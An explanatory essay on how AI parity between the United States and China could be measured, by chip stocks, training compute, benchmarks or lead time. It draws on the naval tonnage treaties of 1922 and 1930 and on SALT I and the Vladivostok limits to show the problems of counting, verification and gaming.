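# Measuring AI parity between rival states by inputs or by capability

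## What AI parity means and what a measure of it must do

Two states have AI parity when both accept that their strength in artificial intelligence is equal, or balanced, under a stated measure. The idea comes from arms control. In the twentieth century, rival powers signed treaties that set equal or proportionate numbers of warships, and later of nuclear missiles, partly so that neither side had to keep building for fear of falling behind. The United States and China have no such treaty for AI, and no agreed way to measure which is ahead or by how much.

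How close China is to AI parity with the United States depends greatly on what one measures. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research institute RAND, put total US computing capacity for AI at roughly ten times China's. It also predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks used to score models. By September 2026, a report from the news agency AFP, carried by TechCentral.ie, ranked the best freely downloadable Chinese models just behind the top American systems.

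A state can own ten times as many AI chips as its rival even though their best models are about equally good. Suppose one state owns ten million chips and its rival owns one million, and each uses 200,000 of them to build its best model. The two models may be about equally good, but the larger owner has 9.8 million chips left for all other work and the smaller has 800,000, a ratio of more than twelve to one. RAND illustrated the point with factories. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many copies cheaply or try out many other designs. Claims such as "China has caught up" and "America is far ahead" are therefore incomplete unless they name a measure.

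### From the chip factory to the deployed model

The candidate measures sit at different points along one chain of production, and most of the vocabulary of the subject comes from that chain.

Factories such as those of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) make AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors for training and running AI models. Engineers rate a chip by how many arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), it performs per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, an American chip from 2023, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision developers commonly use for training. Because countries own a mix of faster and slower chips, analysts often convert a country's whole stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total processing speed.

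Developers then use thousands of these chips together for a training run. A model is at bottom a very long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training is the process of adjusting them, over and over, until the model's outputs improve. The total work that goes into a run is its training compute:

training compute (FLOP) = chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Ten thousand H100s that run at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The two units are easy to confuse. FLOP/s describes a stock of machines and FLOP describes a finished piece of work, and a developer with a tenth of the machines can in principle do the same work in ten times as long. (A thousand-day run would be badly out of date by the time it ended, which is one reason why chip numbers matter.)

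Training an AI model produces a file of weights. The file is easy to copy, but running the model, which is called inference, takes a lot of computing because every answer requires new computation. The number of copies a country can run at once therefore depends on its inference capacity, the computing it has available for running models. RAND described these copies as virtual employees, and by that analogy ten times the computing would mean roughly ten times the staff.

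| Stage | Candidate measure | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Production capacity | H100-equivalents per year |
| Installed chips | Chip stock | H100-equivalents, or total FLOP/s |
| Training run | Training compute | FLOP |
| Training run, allowing for better algorithms | Effective compute | FLOP × an efficiency factor |
| Finished model | Benchmark results | Points or per cent |
| Two finished models compared | Lead time: how long the follower takes to match the leader | Months |
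| Deployed copies | Inference capacity | FLOP/s free for running models |
| Feeding into every stage | Researchers, data, know-how | No natural unit |

Benchmark results and lead time are capability measures, which describe what AI systems can do. The other rows are input measures, which describe what goes into AI. Inference capacity is also an input measure, even though it comes last in the chain, because a count of free chips doesn't measure the quality of the model that runs on them.

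*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that national power will depend both on how capable a state's AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. If that is right, no single row of the table measures national strength, and how far an advantage in one row makes up for a disadvantage in another depends on the task. A state with ten times the chips and a slightly worse model would be better at drafting a million contracts, but it might not be better at finding a flaw in a rival's network that only the best model can find.

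### Why a state would want a measure

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the familiar view that no authority stands above states, so each relies on its own strength and is alarmed when another rises quickly. AI adds to this alarm because it might give a state a military advantage large enough to undo nuclear deterrence, for instance by revealing where a rival's missile submarines are. Merely pursuing such an advantage could tempt a rival to strike while it still can. They recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

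The forecast that AI will deliver an advantage of that size is contested, but fear of such an advantage is enough to create what political scientists call a commitment problem. A state that expects to be much stronger in five years may sincerely promise today not to exploit its strength. But by then it would be able to break the promise, and its rival would be less able to punish it. The rival can foresee this, so it discounts the promise and either races or resorts to sabotage, even if both states would have preferred a settlement.

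Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies described a similar trap in an AFP report on TechCentral.ie. He said the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma at two levels, because neither a single laboratory nor a single country can risk slowing down alone while it fears that its rivals will not.

A measure lets the two sides write down a limit and notice when one of them has passed it, early enough to respond, though it does not make either side more honest. The limit needs a unit, whether it is a cap (neither state may own more than a set number of H100-equivalents), a ratio (for every five that one state owns, the other may own three) or a freeze (no training run may be larger than the largest so far).

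The choice of unit also determines which state has to concede more. Equal caps on chips, set near China's present level, would require the United States to retire most of its stock. A freeze on chips at present levels would hold China at about a tenth of the American total. Parity in benchmark results would require little of either state, since some rankings already place them nearly level, and it would leave the American advantage in computing untouched. Both governments can work this out before talks begin, so when they argue over the unit they will already be negotiating the terms.

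Hendrycks and his co-authors instead place their hopes in deterrence. They expect states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that bids for dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This needs no treaty, but it still needs a measure, because each state must decide how far a rival's project may go and find out how far it has got. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds and surveilling rival projects among the hard problems. Under deterrence, each state picks its own measure and may keep it secret.

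### What a usable measure has to do

A measure could work in an agreement only if both sides could accept it, someone could count it, and each side could verify the other's count.

Rival states can disagree even about what a chip signifies. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how official sources and online publics in the United States and China discussed the Nvidia chips behind R1, the model that the Chinese firm DeepSeek released in January 2025. US officials treated the chips as a leak through a chokepoint, while Chinese state media treated them as proof that a blockade had failed. Liu and Widder conclude that "who is winning?" is the wrong question, because claims about a race justify the spending and restrictions that people later cite as evidence of the race. This is a persuasive criticism of how politicians talk, but a weaker objection to counting chips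 under a treaty, because negotiators need only agree on what counts as one chip, not on what it signifies. Still, a government that believes other countries are deliberately starving it of chips is unlikely to sign a treaty that makes the shortage permanent.

Counting requires a rule that gives a definite number. Chips are separate objects, which makes them easier to count, but their performance varies widely. RAND estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C. A treaty that counted every chip equally would treat the Chinese cluster as three times the size of an American one that does the same work.

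A measure is verifiable if a state could check its rival's figure without taking the rival's word for it. The record so far is discouraging. According to RAND, Huawei breached US export rules by using a proxy company to obtain about three million dies (the bare pieces of silicon that go into chips) from TSMC, which gave China computing power equal to about a million H100s. An estimate of China's stock based on lawful exports and known smuggling would have missed nearly all of that computing power.

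Two further tests conflict with these. A measure should track the strength that the two states worry about, and it should be hard to game. Data centres are about the easiest thing in AI to count, but their number is a poor guide to the quality of the models inside. What a model can do is closer to what generals and finance ministers care about, but it is harder to measure because somebody has to choose the tasks, and a rival can't check test scores by satellite as it can data centres.

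Companies and states will game a measure once it has consequences. The American chip controls of 2022 set their limits by technical specification. Nvidia modified its chips slightly to fit those limits and sold them in China as the A800 and H800, and DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s. Test scores could be gamed in either direction. A company that wants customers has reason to raise its score, even by training on the test questions, while a state under a capability ceiling would want its models to do badly when tested.

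### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have announced nothing close to such a measure. In September 2026 they held a first dialogue on AI within their existing trade consultations, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and the White House announced a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents and a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet again by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. It was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026).

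The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks on the American side, said both presidents accepted that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this understanding appears in no written statement from the meeting, and neither government has explained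 how anyone would monitor it.

Even the timetable is uncertain. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, still described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

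The two governments can set up a hotline or agree on human control of weapons without estimating who is stronger, which may be why they have got as far as they have with both. None of the reported outcomes contains a cap, a ratio or a unit in which to state one. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, made the proposal closest to a counting rule, though it is modest. He proposed that the two sides align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which accidents they must report.

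The stated aims of the two governments help to explain the gap. Many in Washington want a lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, after Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their technological advantage as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned in September that hasty regulation would lose the race to China. American export policy contains a rough measure of the lead Washington wants to preserve. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers may obtain under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Trump has said he wants China to get only "older chips". Washington sets that limit alone, and it tightened the rules again three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

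Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, denied that the United States seeks China's "strangulation" and left room for some kind of deal, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). In the same remarks he insisted on a "favorable balance of power", which is different from an equal one, though he was talking about the Indo-Pacific and not AI.

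Jonathan Czin of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Beijing has a deeply ingrained suspicion that any dialogue on restraint is a trap to slow China down. Czin is an American analyst, but his reading has some support from China. Gao Wen, who sits on a national strategic advisory committee on AI, responded to recent American calls for a slower pace by saying "Development is paramount", The Free Press Journal reported. The suspicion is not unreasonable, given how a freeze on present chip stocks would affect China.

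These aims make it hard to win support for exact equality in Washington or for fixed inferiority in Beijing. But governments have agreed to unequal ratios before, as Japan did for its battleships in 1922.

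## Warship tonnage in the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy negotiated limits on their navies at a conference in Washington between November 1921 and February 1922. They chose to count the weight of capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried the heaviest guns. Japan accepted a limit of three tons for every five that Britain or the United States could own.

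At the opening session, Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, presented a finished plan, which appears in full in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921). Under it, the United States, Britain and Japan would build no capital ships for ten years and scrap many of those they had. The Spectator (1921) reported that 66 would be scrapped, leaving Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. After the ten years, replacements could bring the British and American fleets to 500,000 tons each and the Japanese to 300,000.

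Hughes's naval experts had advised him that capital-ship tonnage was a fair measure of a whole navy. They reasoned that smaller ships existed largely to support capital ships, so the allowance for smaller ships could be set in proportion to capital-ship tonnage. The argument was convenient because capital ships were few and very hard to hide.

### Existing strength and unfinished ships

Hughes proposed to fix each navy's share by its existing strength, which was harder to dispute than a government's claim to need more ships. His own admirals had started from what they thought the country needed. The lecture *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* recounts that the navy's advisory board wanted to let the British and American battle fleets grow to a million tons each and the Japanese fleet to 600,000. In a telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo (*The Secretary of State to the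 Ambassador in Japan*, in the U.S. State Department's papers), Hughes wrote that raising a ratio on grounds of national need would mean going back to competitive building.

The difficulty was how to count unfinished ships. The United States had fifteen capital ships under construction, some more than 60 per cent complete, and had spent over $330 million on them. According to a press report kept by the National Library of New Zealand, the American plan counted each ship in proportion to the work done, so a half-finished ship counted for half its tonnage.

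This rule made a great difference to Japan. On the plan's own figures, America's finished capital ships came to about 728,000 tons. Japan's came to a little over 60 per cent of that, or about two-thirds if one included the new battleship Mutsu. With the unfinished American hulls added in, Hughes could tell Tokyo that the true ratio was nearer 10 to 5 than 10 to 6, and that 6 was therefore generous. Japan's "existing strength" was anything from a half to two-thirds of America's, depending on how one treated the shipyards. (Negotiators counting AI chips would have to decide the same thing about half-built data centres.)

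The Mutsu was the hardest case. Hughes listed it as launched but incomplete, and so due for scrapping. Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had already commissioned it, and they were right, though it had done so only nineteen days before Hughes presented his list. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) notes that schoolchildren had helped pay for the ship through collections, which made it awkward for a Japanese admiral to give up.

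### Why Japan wanted 70 per cent

Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted Hughes's plan in principle but wanted changes to the tonnage figures. The plan offered Japan 60 per cent of the American total, but his navy sought 70 per cent, according to *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* in The National Interest.

The ten points between 60 and 70 were harder to settle because the two navies agreed about what they meant in a war. Japanese planners reckoned that a fleet crossing an ocean to attack needed about 50 per cent more strength than the defender. With 70 Japanese tons for every hundred American, the American margin would be 43 per cent, and by this reckoning Japan could expect to hold its home waters. With 60, the margin would be 67 per cent, and it could not. American naval planners made much the same assessment, according to 1914-1918-online,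 and held out for 60 because of it.

Kato eventually accepted the 60 per cent ratio, over the protests of his own officers, because he valued good relations with Washington and worried about Japan's finances. In exchange he obtained Article XIX of the treaty, which barred the United States from further fortifying its islands in the western Pacific. An American fleet without strong bases there would arrive weaker, so the article made the 60 per cent ratio worth more to Japan. This was an offsetting asymmetry, an advantage in one category that a state accepts as compensation for a disadvantage in another. One contemporary critic, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), thought the public quarrel over the ratio had hidden Japan's real objective.

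Kato also kept the Mutsu. Hughes, Kato and Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, met at Hughes's house on 12 December to work out what the United States and Britain would get in return. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, they treated ships designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916 as a better class of ship. Hughes said that if Japan was to have a second such ship, the United States and Britain would have to build ships of their own. The United States therefore completed two more battleships and scrapped the older Delaware and North Dakota, which took its fleet from 500,650 tons to just under 526,000. Britain could build two new ships and would scrap four old ones when the new ones were ready. The final ceilings all rose by 5 per cent to make room for these changes.

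The exchange looked minor in tons, but Hughes admitted that the difference in fighting efficiency was much larger, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Smaller Navies*. The negotiators used tonnage as the official unit and settled quality by private judgement.

The delegates abandoned existing strength as the basis for the French and Italian limits. Papers Past's *Disarmament* reports that the French delegates objected to a 1921 count because it would penalize France for having stopped building battleships during the war. Italy asked for the same limit as France, whatever it was. Each received 175,000 tons, a third of the American limit.

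The New Zealand delegate's report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), lists the retained fleets ship by ship:

| Power | Capital ships kept | Tons kept | Final ceiling, tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 |
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 |

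The three largest navies were to reach the final ceilings only in 1942, as new ships replaced old ones.

### Defining a ton of warship

A ship's displacement is its weight, which equals the weight of the water it pushes aside when afloat. This weight falls as the ship burns fuel, and the navies did not all record displacement with the same load aboard. The 1922 treaty therefore created a common measure called standard displacement. The text held by the National Library of New Zealand defines it as the weight of the ship fully manned and equipped for sea, with its ammunition, provisions and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve feed water (the spare water for its boilers).

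The treaties left out fuel and boiler water because some navies had to sail farther than others. If fuel had counted towards the limit of 35,000 tons for a new battleship, an American ship that needed 5,000 tons of it to cross the Pacific would have had 30,000 tons left for hull, guns, armour and engines. An Italian ship that needed only 2,000 tons of fuel in the Mediterranean would have had 33,000. Excluding fuel and boiler water removed most of this penalty on long range, but not all of it, because bigger fuel tanks need a bigger hull, and the hull still counted. Naval Gazing (2018) calls the definition a useful compromise but notes that no ship was ever in the condition it describes.

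The compromise made the figure harder to check. The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each power had to tell the others when it laid a keel, when the ship was complete, and what its displacement, length, breadth and draught (how deep it sat in the water) would be. Nobody could hide a battleship for the years it took to build, and an attaché with a good view of the harbour could estimate its length. Weight was harder to estimate, because an extra thousand tons would lower a large cruiser in the water by only a little over a third of a metre, and such a ship might carry twice that weight in fuel. An observer who saw it floating low could not tell whether it was illegally heavy or had just filled its tanks.

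### The cruisers that fitted the limit

Hughes had also proposed totals for smaller warships. Britain and the United States would each have 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined and 90,000 tons of submarines, while Japan would have 270,000 and 54,000. Of the smaller types, only aircraft carriers received agreed totals. Britain wanted to abolish submarines, and when that failed it refused any cap on the ships that hunted them. Salmond recorded the British argument that on average only nine or ten German submarines had operated near the British coast at any one time in the war, yet the navy had needed at least three thousand craft to deal with them. A ton of destroyers was therefore not enough to offset a ton of submarines.

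The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a navy could build as many as it liked. The maximum size soon became the normal one. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* describes a competition in "treaty cruisers", built to the full 10,000 tons with as many 8-inch guns as designers could fit. France and Japan, which had smaller battleship allowances, took particular advantage of the lack of a limit on cruiser numbers.

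The limits on weight also tempted governments to lie about it. According to Naval Gazing, the worst violators were probably the Japanese Mogami class of the 1930s. Japan declared these cruisers at 8,500 tons, but they weighed well over 10,000.

Delegates from the United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva in June 1927 to extend the limits to cruisers. France and Italy refused to attend. The British wanted about seventy cruisers to protect imperial trade routes, and were willing for most to be small ships with 6-inch guns. The Americans wanted fewer, larger ships with 8-inch guns and long range, partly because Article XIX left them few fortified bases in the Pacific.

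A limit on total tonnage could not settle the dispute, because 420,000 tons would allow seventy cruisers of 6,000 tons or forty-two of 10,000. The British thought an equal total low enough to satisfy the Americans would leave them too few ships, while a higher one would let the Americans build a fleet of large cruisers that could outgun Britain's small ones. For the Americans, a ban on building more large cruisers meant giving up the only type they had much use for. The conference broke up in August without agreement, and relations between the two countries were at a low point afterwards, according to Hall (1982). In 1929 Congress authorised fifteen cruisers in addition to the eight it had approved in 1924 (U.S. Naval Institute, *Naval Race*, 1938).

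### The yardstick of 1929

In the spring of 1929 the American delegate Hugh Gibson took a new idea to a disarmament meeting in Geneva. Time called it the Hoover Formula, after the new president, Herbert Hoover, but it became better known as the yardstick. It would convert each ship's real tonnage into equivalent tons, with a discount for age and for lighter guns:

equivalent tons = displacement × age factor × gun factor

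The following example uses illustrative weights, not the American navy's own. In it, a ship loses 2.5 per cent of its value for each year of age, and the gun factor is 1 for 8-inch guns and 0.8 for 6-inch guns.

- A new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns: 10,000 × 1 × 1 = 10,000 equivalent tons.
- A ten-year-old 6,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns: 6,000 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 3,600 equivalent tons.

The first ship counts as 1.7 of the second by plain tonnage and as 2.8 by the yardstick. Britain could keep many small, ageing cruisers while the United States built fewer large ones, and the two governments could call the result parity. Effective compute now applies the same idea to AI.

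The difficulty was choosing the weights. If the factor for 6-inch guns were cut from 0.8 to 0.6, the older cruiser would fall to 2,700 equivalent tons. The total for a navy with thirty of them would drop from 108,000 to 81,000, and under a fixed ceiling that navy could then build almost three more large cruisers, even though its existing ships had not changed. The dispute at Geneva had been about how much a small cruiser was worth beside a large one, and the formula turned it into a dispute about the size of this factor.

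Under a cap, a government wants its own weapons to count for little. A report of August 1929, Papers Past's *Reduction of Sea Power*, predicted that Washington would give a "low valuation" to cruisers meant mainly for policing the seas, and this would have suited Britain very well. Both sides also had reason to sound weak. In Papers Past's *Formula Found*, Senator William Borah compared Britain's fifty modern cruisers, and eight more under construction, with eighteen American ones built or under construction. That December, according to Papers Past's *Powers Navy Strength*, the British naval writer Hector Bywater claimed that the Americans' own yardstick proved the British navy greatly inferior in every category except small cruisers.

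A formula of this kind is also hard to explain to voters. The Thames Star's *Dawes’ Naval “Yardstick”* (1929) reported that Charles Dawes, the American ambassador in London, hoped whoever drafted the final agreement would write something the public could follow rather than show off their learning.

### Separate categories in the London Treaty

The treaty that the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London in April 1930 had no general formula. It divided the smaller warships into categories and gave each category its own ceiling in ordinary standard tons. (France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but did not accept these ceilings.)

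| Category | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The 1930 treaty allowed the United States eighteen large cruisers to Britain's fifteen, and allowed Britain 48,700 more tons of small cruisers. An American offer that February, preserved in Papers Past, had proposed the same trade with a British advantage of 42,000 tons. The negotiators only had to agree on this one exchange between large and small cruisers, which was much easier than agreeing on what every ship of every age was worth.

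A small part of the yardstick survived. The United States could give up to three of its eighteen large cruisers and take 15,166 tons of small ones in place of each. For that purpose only, a ton of small cruiser was worth about two-thirds of a ton of large cruiser. The treaty also let a navy shift tonnage between small cruisers and destroyers, ton for ton, up to a tenth of the category that received it. This gave planners some freedom, and the cap limited the harm a mistaken exchange rate could do.

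Separate categories also made it easier to reach agreement with Japan. Its delegates had again asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage, this time in everything except battleships and carriers (Papers Past's *Conference on Navies*). They got 60 per cent in large cruisers, 70 per cent in small cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines, which averaged 69.8 per cent across all four categories. Each government could cite the category that suited it at home, although the agreement was still bitterly controversial in Japan.

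Navies, however, designed ships around the limits of the treaty categories. Under the 1922 treaty, only carriers of more than 10,000 tons counted, so Japan set out to build the Ryujo at about 8,000. The 1930 treaty closed this loophole by defining a carrier as a warship designed to carry aircraft "whatever its displacement", according to the text on NavWeaps. Japan's Mogami-class cruisers carried 6.1-inch guns, the largest allowed in the small-cruiser category, and Japan replaced these with 8-inch guns after the treaties lapsed.

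### What tonnage could not count

Tonnage worked better as a unit of account than the fate of the treaties might suggest. Five governments accepted it, it was easy to add up, and a ship of 35,000 tons was too big to conceal. The limits ended the battleship race of 1921, and the United States scrapped hulls on which it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) credits the conference with averting that race but also blames the treaty system for slowing British and American rearmament in the 1930s. Japan left the system at the end of 1936 because it would no longer accept a smaller allowance, not because of any problem with counting tonnage.

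Fleets of equal tonnage could have ships of unequal quality. In the 1920s an American official, quoted by Time, admitted that thirteen of his navy's eighteen battleships had inadequate gun range, thirteen had inadequate underwater protection, and six still needed converting from coal to oil. The fleet still had its full treaty tonnage. He thought that no mathematical ratio could cover every factor in naval strength.

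Hughes's plan set no limit on aircraft because navies could so readily adapt commercial types. Merchant ships that could take guns posed a similar problem. Salmond warned in 1922 that the treaty restrained the battleship while leaving its most formidable enemy free to grow. His table lists the British battlecruiser Repulse at 26,500 tons. Japanese aircraft sank it and the new battleship Prince of Wales off Malaya in December 1941.

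The treaties also did not count training. The Japanese navy trained hard for night fighting, partly to make up for its smaller allowance of ships. In August 1942, seven Japanese cruisers and a destroyer surprised a larger Allied force at night off Savo Island. They sank four heavy cruisers and lost no ships in the battle.

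## Equal totals or offsetting advantages in SALT I and the Jackson Amendment

The naval treaties compared warships with warships, but by the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had built such different nuclear forces that no single count could describe both fairly. In 1972 the two governments tried balancing one kind of advantage against another, and two years later they replaced that balance with equal numbers.

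President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow in May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles for five years. A launcher is a missile silo on land or a missile tube on a submarine. Silos and submarines are large and slow to build, so each state could check the other's total with its own satellites and intelligence (called "national technical means"), without sending inspectors.

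The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists the limits:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

Each state could add submarine launchers only by dismantling older launchers, so neither could reach its submarine ceiling and keep all its land-based missiles. The United States, for example, could reach its ceiling of 710 submarine launchers by giving up 54 old land-based launchers, as the Aerospace Corporation (2021) explains. The American total was therefore 1,710 whichever mix Washington chose. The Soviet total was about 2,358, or 38 per cent more.

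### Why Washington accepted fewer launchers

The agreement did not limit long-range bombers or nuclear forces based near Soviet territory, and the United States led in both, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. The forces near Soviet territory included aircraft in Europe and missile submarines that sailed from Scotland and Spain. The Soviet Union had wanted to count these forces but dropped the demand.

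The agreement also did not count the warheads on each missile. American engineers had developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to send several warheads to separate targets. A Minuteman III missile with three warheads threatened three targets but counted as only one launcher. Gerald Ford inherited the agreement when he became president in 1974. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *The Vladivostok Summit Meeting on Arms Control* includes his recollection that the United States had put MIRVs on almost half its missiles while the Soviet Union had deployed none.

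American officials also argued that a freeze stopped the side that was growing. Soviet land-based missiles had risen from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the talks, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing document from the month of the signing, estimated that the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have more than 80 within five years. The United States had no missile submarines under construction that it could speed up in time.

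This was a reasonable argument, but it depended on a forecast. An analysis published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) points out that the argument compared the agreed levels with what might have happened by 1977 and ignored the levels at the start of the talks. Even according to the briefing notes, the Soviet Union might not have intended to build any more.

### What Senator Jackson wanted made equal

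Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who favoured large defence budgets, thought the American advantages would not last. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, he complained that the agreement froze a four-to-one Soviet advantage in missile payload and left Moscow free to multiply its warheads. The agreement's weak point, as Jackson saw, was that it guaranteed the Soviet lead in launchers for five years but did not preserve the American lead in MIRVs that was supposed to offset it. In 1922, by contrast, Japan had got its compensation, a ban on new American fortifications, written into the treaty.

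The Soviet Union successfully tested its first MIRV in August 1973, only fifteen months after the signing.

In September 1972 the Senate voted 56 to 35 for Jackson's amendment to the resolution approving the agreement. The amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would "not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior" to the Soviet limits (Arms Control Wonk, *The Jackson Amendment*, 2009). The administration supported the amendment. The Baltimore Sun thought this support odd in an editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972).

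The amendment expressed the opinion of Congress and was not legally binding. But the next agreement was to be a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Thirty-four senators could therefore defeat it, and 56 had just sided with Jackson. *SALT II*, the OSD Historical Office's official Pentagon history, reports that Nixon even did Jackson the unusual favour of letting him pick the general who would represent the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) at the next talks.

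The amendment did not specify the unit for measuring equality, and Jackson's own explanations changed over the summer. On 3 August he asked for the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. By 11 August he wanted equal launchers with an allowance for payload, and on 7 September he added bombers. The Soviet lead was 38 per cent in missile launchers but only about 14 per cent with bombers included (2,500 to 2,200, on the figures American officials were using that autumn). U.S. Congress' *Public Law 92-448* (1972) quotes the declaration Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow, which also based relations on "the principle of equality" without defining it.

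### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok

In October 1974 Brezhnev offered Ford's Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, a ten-year deal with 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. Brezhnev justified the difference as compensation for British and French submarine missiles. American plans called for only 1,976 launchers, and Kissinger told Ford that 200 extra Soviet ones would bring no meaningful military advantage. He still advised Ford to insist on equal numbers, as Jackson's standard required, because of the political reaction at home.

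Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November. They agreed to allow each side 2,400 delivery vehicles, a total that now included heavy bombers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire*. Up to 1,320 of these could be missiles with MIRVs, and each side could choose its own mix. The limit on missiles with MIRVs was essential. Before the summit, Kissinger had warned Ford that with equal totals alone the Soviet Union could "MIRV everything", according to a transcript in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

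The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that on the second day the leaders also tried to trade limits on different weapons. Ford offered to ban missiles with a range of more than 3,000 kilometres from American bombers if Brezhnev would put MIRVs on no more than 200 of his heaviest missiles. Kissinger admitted that 200 or 300 heavy missiles made no strategic difference, but said that a Soviet limit would help politically to balance the American one. Brezhnev replied that the arrangement did not give equal security. After a break, the leaders dropped both limits and kept the equal totals.

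Some unequal concessions remained outside the equal totals. Kissinger promised Brezhnev a letter stating that the United States did not intend to use its base at Rota, Spain, for nuclear-armed submarines after 1983. Ford spoke publicly of "firm and equal limits", a phrase preserved by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. The limits were also rather high, with the American one 424 launchers above the planned force.

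### The dispute over throw-weight

James Schlesinger, Ford's Secretary of Defense, thought Kissinger was equalising the wrong thing. Schlesinger cared about throw-weight, the total weight a missile can send towards its targets, including its warheads and the equipment that releases them. The heaviest Soviet missiles had about eight times the throw-weight of a Minuteman III, so they could carry many more warheads of the same size, or fewer but much more powerful ones.

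The extra weight had partly made up for poor Soviet accuracy. If accuracy improved as well, the warheads could destroy missiles in their silos. Schlesinger calculated that a Soviet attack might leave only about 100 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kissinger and William Colby, the head of the CIA, answered that American submarines and bombers could still retaliate. Schlesinger did not dispute this, but said that only the land-based missiles gave a president the option of a limited strike.

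One proposal from Schlesinger's own team in 1973 shows how far the measures could diverge:

| | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| Warheads on them | 3,000 | 3,000 | None |
| Throw-weight, pounds | 1.7 million | 3 million | 76% |

A negotiator could have called this either parity or Soviet superiority without getting any number wrong. Earlier that year, Kissinger had asked his colleagues whether equality meant equal ability to strike first, to strike second, to destroy the other's society, or simply equal numbers of launchers and warheads.

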